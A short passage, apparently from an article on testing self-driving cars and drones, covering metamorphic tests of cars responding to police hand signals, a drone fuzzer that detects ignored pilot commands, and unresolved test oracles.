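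A metamorphic relation would work for clear signals. The tester runs a scenario at a junction with a green light, then repeats it with an officer holding up a hand. The car should cross in the first run and wait in the second, and the distance it travels past the stop line in the second run is the size of the violation. The search can then vary the officer's position, clothing and timing, and the traffic that partly hides the gesture.

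Drone testers have made more progress with human commands than car testers. Chambers and colleagues built SaFUZZ, which can detect when a drone ignores its pilot. They built it partly in response to accidents such as one in 2022, when a pilot reportedly lost control of a drone after a mode switch and it hit a crewed aircraft fighting a wildfire. Drone testers have an easier task because a pilot's command arrives as one of a few known codes, while a car has to work out from camera images who is giving an instruction and what it means. Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer. Testers can generate these scenes, but they can't write an oracle for them until someone decides what the car should do.
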